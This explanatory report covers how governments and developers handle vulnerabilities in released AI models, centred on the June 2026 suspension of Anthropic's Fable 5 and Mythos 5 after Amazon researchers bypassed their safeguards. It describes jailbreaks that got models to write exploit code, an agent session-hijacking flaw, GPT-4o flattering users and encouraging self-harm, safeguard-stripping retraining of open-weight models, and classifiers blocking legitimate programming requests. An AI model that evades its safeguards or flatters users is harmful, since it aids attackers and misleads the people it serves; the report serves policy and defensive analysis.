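# How governments and AI developers handle vulnerabilities in released models: information sharing, time to fix, and suspension

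## What a vulnerability in a released AI model is, and who can act on it

A model vulnerability is a weakness in a released AI model, or in the safeguards around it, that lets someone obtain behaviour the developer meant to prevent. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write computer code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers try to stop them from helping with tasks such as making chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks, but people regularly find ways around the safeguards after release. Someone then has to decide who should hear about the weakness, how long the developer gets to fix it, and whether the public can keep using the model in the meantime.

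Computer security has long had an established process for handling vulnerabilities. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) traces it to 1988, when CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began taking reports of software flaws and coordinating repairs among the companies affected. AI has no process as well established. This became obvious in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to take its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after releasing them.

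### How a hosted model reaches its users

Most people who use AI models use hosted ones, which run on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud provider. Users reach a hosted model through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send it requests. Fable 5, for example, was available to the public through Anthropic's own apps and coding tools and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Users see only the model's answers. Its weights, the numbers that training produced and that turn a request into an answer, stay on the server.

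Every exchange therefore passes through machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and most safeguards are located there. Safeguards are the measures that prevent misuse of a model: training to refuse, classifiers, access rules and monitoring.

Refusal training changes a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, explains that developers train models towards answers that human raters prefer. They also attack their own models and train them to handle those attacks.

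A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-step design. First, a probe that needs very little computation screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while working on an answer. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a stronger classifier checks both sides of the conversation. The two steps together add about 1% to computing costs. When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a cybersecurity request, the user gets a notice and an older, weaker model answers instead.

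Access rules determine who can use the model, and monitoring is meant to detect misuse after it happens. According to VKTR, Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that none of these layers is a perfect defence alone. The company relies on the combination, which engineers call defence in depth. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some innocent ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, some programmers who asked reasonable questions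 got no answer.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The best-known way to exploit a model vulnerability is a jailbreak, a prompt or prompting method that gets past the model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes qualitatively between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyber.

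Some model vulnerabilities involve more than a jailbreak, or no jailbreak at all. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker remotely control a user's session and impersonate the user. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the method as chaining conventional software flaws with hijacking of the AI agent.

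Three other things get confused with model vulnerabilities in public debate. One is a bug that a model finds in somebody else's software. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), which presents an article by Melissa Hathaway, describes how AI models now find exploitable bugs at a speed that software makers cannot easily match. Such a bug is in the other company's code, and that company has to fix it. The two are easy to confuse because one sign of a model vulnerability may be that the model finds software bugs it should have declined to look for. The report behind the June 2026 order concerned a case of this kind.

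*FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting system (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), defines an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A researcher who gets weapons instructions out of a model in a test and tells only the developer has found a vulnerability. Nobody has been hurt yet, and acting early is meant to prevent harm.

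Developers also release some dangerous capabilities on purpose. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, some of which Mythos 5 lacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 would go only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. If a member of that group uses Mythos 5 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for defensive work, that is a use Anthropic intended, whereas the same output from Fable 5 would point to a vulnerability. People may still think Anthropic was unwise to release Mythos 5, but a technical fix would not resolve that disagreement.

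The definition therefore depends on what the developer intended, so a developer that forbids very little will have very few vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) has the same problem, because it defines a flaw relative to the intent and scope set by the model's creators or deployers. Longpre and colleagues reduce the problem by counting breaches of an "explicit or implicit policy", so a model that gives out nerve agent recipes can be called flawed even if its developer never wrote a rule against it. Relying on intent does classify some cases well. Tricking Claude into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation, is not a vulnerability under either reading, because Anthropic publishes those instructions itself.

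A harder case is a harmless request that is normally blocked. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, low-risk dual uses, and benign work such as debugging. Finding a software bug that other available models can also find belongs to the low-risk group. Anthropic expects to allow many requests in that group but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. If a user rephrases such a request and Fable 5 complies, it is unclear whether the user obtained behaviour the developer meant to prevent.

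It makes more sense to call a way into the margin a vulnerability, and to ask separately how serious it is. One can argue that it isn't one, because Anthropic writes that it would prefer to allow many of the uses inside the margin, and an attacker gains nothing from an answer that a weaker model gives freely. But Anthropic chose where to put the boundary, knowing what it would block, and included the margin as a buffer. Someone who gets into the buffer has shown that the boundary can be bypassed at that point. Only more testing can establish whether the same technique also works for the exploits and the ransomware, and an official who has just read the first report has reason to worry that it might.

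Anthropic likewise classes such cases as "minor" jailbreaks. The draft rating scheme of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is consistent with this. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that a score of zero on that scheme does not mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers may ignore it.

Companies sometimes use "jailbreak" more narrowly. When a researcher posted a supposed jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it wasn't one, because the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals but had not got past the separate classifiers or obtained meaningful help with anything dangerous. FAR.AI counts refusal training as a safeguard and calls any technique that gets past safeguards a jailbreak, which would include this one. The company may well be right about the classifiers, and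 that affects how dangerous the technique was, but the refusals are still a safeguard.

### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary bug

A typical software bug can be traced to specific lines of code. If a programmer forgot to check the length of an input, for example, someone can find the line and add the check, and the attack stops working for good. A language model has no such line to fix. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that because machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, their weaknesses are harder to pin down precisely and may still be easy to exploit.

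The chipmaker NVIDIA goes further and argues that most such weaknesses do not belong in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. It considers a model's susceptibility to hostile inputs a statistical property of the model, which application builders have to design around. This is a reasonable rule for the catalogue. It is a less convincing reason not to call such a weakness a vulnerability in a hosted product, because the developer sells the model and its safeguards together and designed the safeguards to withstand such inputs.

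Attacks can also succeed through repetition, since a prompt that fails once may work on the next try. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, so *p* would be roughly 7%, and an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. This estimate is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent: a skilled attacker learns from each failure, and some requests may never work. Still, it shows why a safeguard that stops more than nine attempts in ten may fail against a persistent attacker, and why the monitoring layer, which can detect repeated failures, is so important.

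For this reason FAR.AI measures robustness in dollars. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 across all domains and $24 for cyber alone, and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under $300. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000 for either model. These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. Within days of publication, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, cited a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks, so a model that withstands one set of tests can still be jailbroken by someone else.

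Almost nobody in the field expects a model that no one can jailbreak. Anthropic writes that full robustness is "probably impossible". Developers have an interest in lowering expectations, but bodies with no model to sell report much the same thing. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers need specific examples of failure to train against, so they are still responding to known attacks while attackers look for new ones. This doesn't prove that full robustness is impossible, and there are signs of progress. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Developers can often fix individual jailbreaks too, and FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a class of attack that already has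 a defence. But no developer can guarantee that the current vulnerability is the last, so a rule that kept a model offline until it had none would keep it offline indefinitely.

### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this assumes that somebody can still change the model. The developer of a hosted model can, and every user gets the new version at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer can also loosen a safeguard after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change that made the biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests.

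Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, and the developer has no control over a copy once it is downloaded. Classifiers and monitoring are separate from the weights, so users can choose not to run them. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further training can remove it, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Nobody can recall downloaded copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was getting more than three million downloads a month, and OpenAI had no equivalent of the GPT-4o reversal for that model. Websites that host the files can take them down, which stops casual users, and the developer can publish a repaired version, but users don't have to install it.

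Repair deadlines and suspension orders therefore work mainly for hosted models. For an open-weight model, the decision that matters most comes before release. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, deadlines and orders would be as limited for the stolen copy as for an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

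### Who can act, and in what order

| Party | What it can do about a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Finder | Report it, publish it, sell it or use it |
| Developer | Confirm it, change the safeguards or the model, restrict or withdraw access |
| Cloud host | Cut off or restore the model for its own customers |
| Government tester (CAISI, UK AISI) | Look for vulnerabilities and check repairs, often with access that outsiders lack |
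| Security agency | Warn the operators of networks at risk, take in reports, advise on disclosure |
| Regulator | Impose legal duties or restrictions on the developer |
| Users | Report odd behaviour; switch to another model if they lose this one |

One organisation may hold several of these roles. Amazon's researchers wrote the report on Fable 5, Amazon's cloud offers the model to customers, and Amazon is helping Anthropic draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. Government bodies differ in what they can compel. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives advice. It thinks schemes that invite outsiders to report safeguard bypasses could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.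 An export control, which the US government used in June 2026, binds the company as soon as it takes effect.

A vulnerability that a developer learns about goes through up to six stages. The finder sends a report. In triage, the developer checks that the technique works and judges how serious it is. Mitigation quickly lowers the risk until a fix is ready, for example by closing an abusive account. The fix addresses the weakness itself, often by retraining a classifier. In verification, someone tests the fix, preferably someone who didn't make it. In restoration, the developer turns back on whatever it had switched off.

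The process can be quick. OpenAI deployed fixes for the two ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day, though these were partly conventional software bugs and so probably easier to fix than a jailbreak. The process can also stall at the first stage. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received an automated reply. The stages can also happen in a different sequence. By Anthropic's account, the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came first, and the company and the government reviewed the evidence together over the next two weeks.

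## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By about 10 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, users had lost access to Fable 5, and the company had announced that both models were going offline worldwide. Anthropic and the US government agree on the main dates and the shutdown itself, but disagree about what they said to each other in the hours before the order. Much of the evidence on that point comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

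### The release and Amazon's report

Fable 5 was the first of Anthropic's Mythos-class models that the general public could use. In April, the company had shared an earlier Mythos model with a small number of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets them find and patch vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic considered that model's hacking capabilities too dangerous for wider release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the evening of 12 June, says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

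Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company notified the government of the launch several times and the government did not object. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a stronger claim from Anthropic, that the government explicitly approved the deployment. Officials would have less basis for blaming Anthropic for the release if they had approved it than if they had only not objected. One administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic had said publicly at launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks.

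Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and found a way past its safeguards. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the model identified several software vulnerabilities this way.

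In one case the model also wrote code showing how someone could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and the company first mentioned the exploit code in a fuller account on 30 June. The omission matters because Anthropic's own scheme treats developing exploits as riskier than finding bugs. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, but its first statement made the report that officials were reacting to sound less serious than it was.

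Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the government about the report on Thursday 11 June. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he raised the finding during a call with White House officials that had already been scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-driven cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

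Axios describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials that night to share the report. It says at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. A source in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* also said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Neither outlet names the others, so it is unclear whether they had found anything themselves or were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's report. Amazon declined to discuss the conversations, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

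### The calls and the letter of 12 June

Politico reported on the 24 hours before the order. According to Digital Today's summary of that report, Bessent met urgently with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Officials then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who took the call about 75 minutes later. Three calls followed. The officials wanted Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, Amodei argued that the weakness was limited and specific, unlike a full jailbreak, which would let someone use the model without any restrictions.

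The models remained available. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Amodei at President Trump's direction, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick told him that the company had to resolve the issue fast and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m.

The Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item or activity. As quoted by News Times (2026), Lutnick extended the requirement "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He warned of criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that the department relied on powers over technology that a foreign military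 or spy agency might obtain. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

Anthropic complied that evening, and its other models stayed online. It publicly called the order a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company wrote that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

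### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country, even if the person is in the United States. This is called a deemed export. The order in the letter therefore covered foreign customers, foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not forbid Americans to use either model.

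Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The developer of a hosted model can usually see an account, a payment method and the approximate location of a connection, but these don't establish nationality. Many requests also come through other companies' software, and the developer may never deal directly with the people using it. A company could require identity documents from every user if it had time, but the order took effect immediately, so the only sure way to comply was to switch off both models for everyone.

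Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. That is right in a narrow sense, since the order in theory allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans only. But the account of Lutnick's call that a US official gave to Axios suggests that Anthropic had less choice. According to the official, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

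If the official is right, the nationality rule was a means of getting the models offline quickly. An early critic, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. On the official's account, the order was deliberately broad, though it could still have been unwise. The claim comes from one unnamed official who spoke three weeks later, when the administration had some interest in presenting the outcome as planned.

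### What each side says about the calls

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and was previously the administration's AI and crypto czar, gave the government's side under his own name in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had identified the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of his account, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly issued the export control. Sacks added that Anthropic had always told others to put safety first but had now put a consumer product ahead of safety.

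Anthropic's version is that it had 90 minutes and no details. These are the main points on which the accounts differ:

| Point | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get the model pulled (an official, to Axios) | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes (a source, to Axios) |
| Evidence | Officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak (Sacks) | The government gave only verbal evidence, and the letter had no specifics (Anthropic) |
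| Response | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Sacks) | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue (a source, to Axios) |
| Danger | The bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities (officials, as Herrera and Nolan report) | The bypass was narrow, and other models could do the same (Anthropic) |

The two sides' accounts agree more than their tone suggests. Both say that, before imposing controls, the administration asked Anthropic to take the models down, and that Anthropic left them up and disputed the danger. They also seem to agree that it took an hour and a quarter to get Amodei on the phone. Unnamed officials presented the delay as a sign of arrogance, while Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), cited the same length of time to show that he had been available.

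The accounts of the warning may conflict partly because of wording. The source familiar with Anthropic who spoke to Herrera and Nolan said the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the *export* of Fable a national security threat. That could be true even if officials had spent the morning talking about a jailbreak. Likewise, the letter could have lacked details even if Anthropic already knew a good deal from Amazon. By that evening the company had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. The claims of hours of pleading and of a first call at 1 p.m. are harder to reconcile, and settling the question would require a record of the calls.

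Politico also reported that Amodei asked for more time and more information. This fits both versions. A request for time is not an agreement to withdraw the product, and an official who wants an answer within 90 minutes may well take it as a refusal.

Sacks's charge is easier to assess if fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model are considered separately. Anthropic's eventual fix, a new classifier that the government tested, was part of a process that lasted more than two weeks. If the deadline was in fact 90 minutes, Anthropic could not have properly fixed the flaw that afternoon, but it could have paused access. It took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The option to pause is probably the government's best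 argument. Anthropic itself had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the public, and a partner with no obvious reason to harm the company had got past the safeguards within two days. Officials could not know by Friday afternoon how much further the technique would reach.

An administration official also responded to the point about other models, telling Axios that the government did not consider them national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a bypass matters because of the capabilities it could expose, even if the first person to use it finds only minor bugs. Anthropic replies that the technique gave access to none of those capabilities.

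The main evidence from named sources is Sacks's account, Anthropic's published statements and later testimony from a Commerce official. IAPP's incomplete list of call participants, taken from Politico's report, does not include Sacks. Unnamed people on one side or the other are the sources for the 1 p.m. call, the hours of early-morning talks, Lutnick's remark about the goal and nearly all the claims about who was rude to whom. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* relies on an anonymous senior official for its central charge, and the complaint in the Axios headline about being "screwed" is also anonymous. These remarks are decent evidence that officials were angry, but weaker evidence of what Amodei told them.

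### Earlier disputes that may have shaped the decision

Anthropic and the administration already had reasons to distrust each other. Months earlier, the Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The talks failed, and in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Anthropic's models in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

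Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June shutdown. Two days later, he wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out (Fortune, 2026). Sacks and a White House official both denied that the shutdown was connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The denials are self-interested, but some evidence supports them. Bessent, who received Jassy's warning, had worked with Wiles to repair relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, and nothing in Hegseth's post suggests that he had a hand in the order.

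The concern over who had access to Mythos is more likely to have mattered. Project Glasswing began with 12 partners and soon added about 40 more American companies. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

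Anthropic cut off the firm's access. The White House says it had threatened export controls over it, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company acted without any such threat. Duncan writes that officials considered export controls at the time and held off once Anthropic revoked the access. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

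This would explain several odd features of the June order. Officials could act within about a day of Jassy's call because they had already considered the same measure. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. And it restricted foreigners, which makes more sense as a response to foreign access than to a jailbreak that an American could use just as easily. One person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order.

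Other evidence suggests that the jailbreak was the reason for the order. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House did not raise Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak, and Sacks gave the jailbreak as the reason in his post. The two models also share an underlying system, which could be reason enough to restrict both. It seems most likely that the Amazon report triggered the order and that the earlier quarrel over access made officials more willing to issue it, but the government has not confirmed that the quarrel played a role.

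### The talks and the objections from outside

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. Tom Brown, a co-founder, spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross, and on Monday 15 June a technical team met officials at the Commerce Department. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had ended with the controls still in place and no clear next step. According to press reports at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which most experts think is impossible with current methods.

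Security specialists sided with Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers in the Amazon report had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask and that the government's response was out of proportion. Unlike most commentators, she had read the report, though Anthropic had chosen to show it to her.

A group of cybersecurity experts then wrote an open letter to the administration. According to Axios, their main point was that other leading AI models had the same issue that Amazon had reported in Anthropic's. If so, removing one company's models would do little to keep the technique from attackers, while defenders would lose a useful tool. The letter does not refute the official's argument about the bar set by Mythos, because a shared weakness could still be more dangerous in a more capable model.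 But it does mean the government needs to show that the technique gave access to something in Fable 5 that the other models lacked.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what analysis his department had done before acting and whether Anthropic's models really differed from their rivals. Duncan noted that day that the government had still not officially explained the order. Sacks's post was the closest thing to an official explanation.

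Politico reported on 18 June that Anthropic and the US government were working on a deal to restore the models and to develop a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

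The same people said that Amodei reduced friction by taking a hands-off role. A source for Axios denied that he ever stepped back, and credited the progress to Brown's ability to go through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. The US official said that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already resolved everything, and that CAISI and the NSA rejected its first changes as inadequate. But Anthropic's published timeline mentions no rejection and describes close work with the government on an improved classifier. If the official's account is accurate, the suspension led to stronger safeguards than Anthropic would have settled for on its own.

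### The return of the models

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its efforts had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a set of US organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Its users were a short list of vetted American organisations, which the government could approve one by one without having to check nationality at scale. Fable 5 would be open to anyone with an account, so its safety depended much more on the safeguards that Amazon had got past. Wingrove and Metz read the continued restriction as a sign that the government was still wary of making the technology broadly available, even with those safeguards.

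By 27 June, most agencies had concluded that Fable 5 could safely return, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), but the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree. The Pentagon, which was in litigation with Anthropic, now had a say in when the order would end, whatever part their dispute had played in the original decision.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on Tuesday 30 June. In a post quoted in FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on an evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the models now presented. Diversion is a standard term in export control law for a product reaching a user, or being used for a purpose, that the authorities did not approve. His use of the term is therefore only slight evidence that foreign access had been a concern from the start.

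His letter to Anthropic that day named three commitments by the company:

- to detect and address security risks proactively, as DW reports from the text that Reuters saw;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

The second and third points appear in the Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who also quote the department as reserving the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The quoted text includes no test or deadline for either condition, so the company had its models back without any firm assurance that it would keep them. The arrangement also covered "future models", which took it well beyond the flaw that had prompted it. In its own announcement, Anthropic offered more than the three points, including early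 government access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks offline. It came back first on Anthropic's own services, and outside cloud platforms were to follow. Mythos 5 took longer to reach all its intended users. Exports no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

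### What later hearings and documents added

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the order was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand.

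Kessler gave this account to Congress on the record, which makes it firmer than the anonymous accounts. It is also consistent with them. The US official who spoke to Axios also said that the government ran its own tests after Amazon's warning, so the call could have prompted an evaluation on which officials then based the order. It is unclear how thorough that evaluation was. About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, and in the reported answers Kessler did not say what CAISI tested in that time or what it found.

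Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through a formal interagency review, and said that a letter of this kind did not require one. Officials from several agencies had talked to one another on 11 and 12 June, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary export licence applications, did not have to approve the order.

On 3 August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four colleagues were still asking for the administration's reasoning. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but objected that it had negotiated the outcome out of public view. They asked how the administration would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable flaws from capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk, and what opportunity companies would have to present technical evidence. They gave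 the administration 30 days to reply.

Anthropic later warned investors, in its prospectus for a public share offering, that government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on 2 October. Companies routinely list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how much the June suspension cost.

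## Judging how serious a vulnerability is

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued about whether Fable 5 should stay online without agreeing on how dangerous Amazon's finding was. If the technique gave anyone access to Mythos-level hacking, officials had good reason to want the model offline that afternoon. If it only got Fable 5 to do debugging that other coding models do every day, cutting off every user was disproportionate. Repair deadlines also depend on severity, since a week could be far too long to leave a serious flaw open but needlessly short for fixing a minor one.

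When Anthropic restored the model, it wrote that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which findings were most urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. Four days earlier, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had also blamed the lack of an established process. It noted that the two sides still disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was two weeks after the order.

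### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it has no rating for jailbreaks like the chemical weapons one that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI.

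Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Ordinary tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks and types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
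| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could take an expert prompter weeks to run and still give an experienced hacker something new. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker must still supply much of the expertise to sort good answers from bad ones.

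Anthropic puts most weight on whether a jailbreak helps experts and "not only novices". This is debatable, because novices greatly outnumber experts, and a technique that made thousands of them moderately competent could do a lot of damage even if it taught experts nothing. The draft does give novices some weight, since a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

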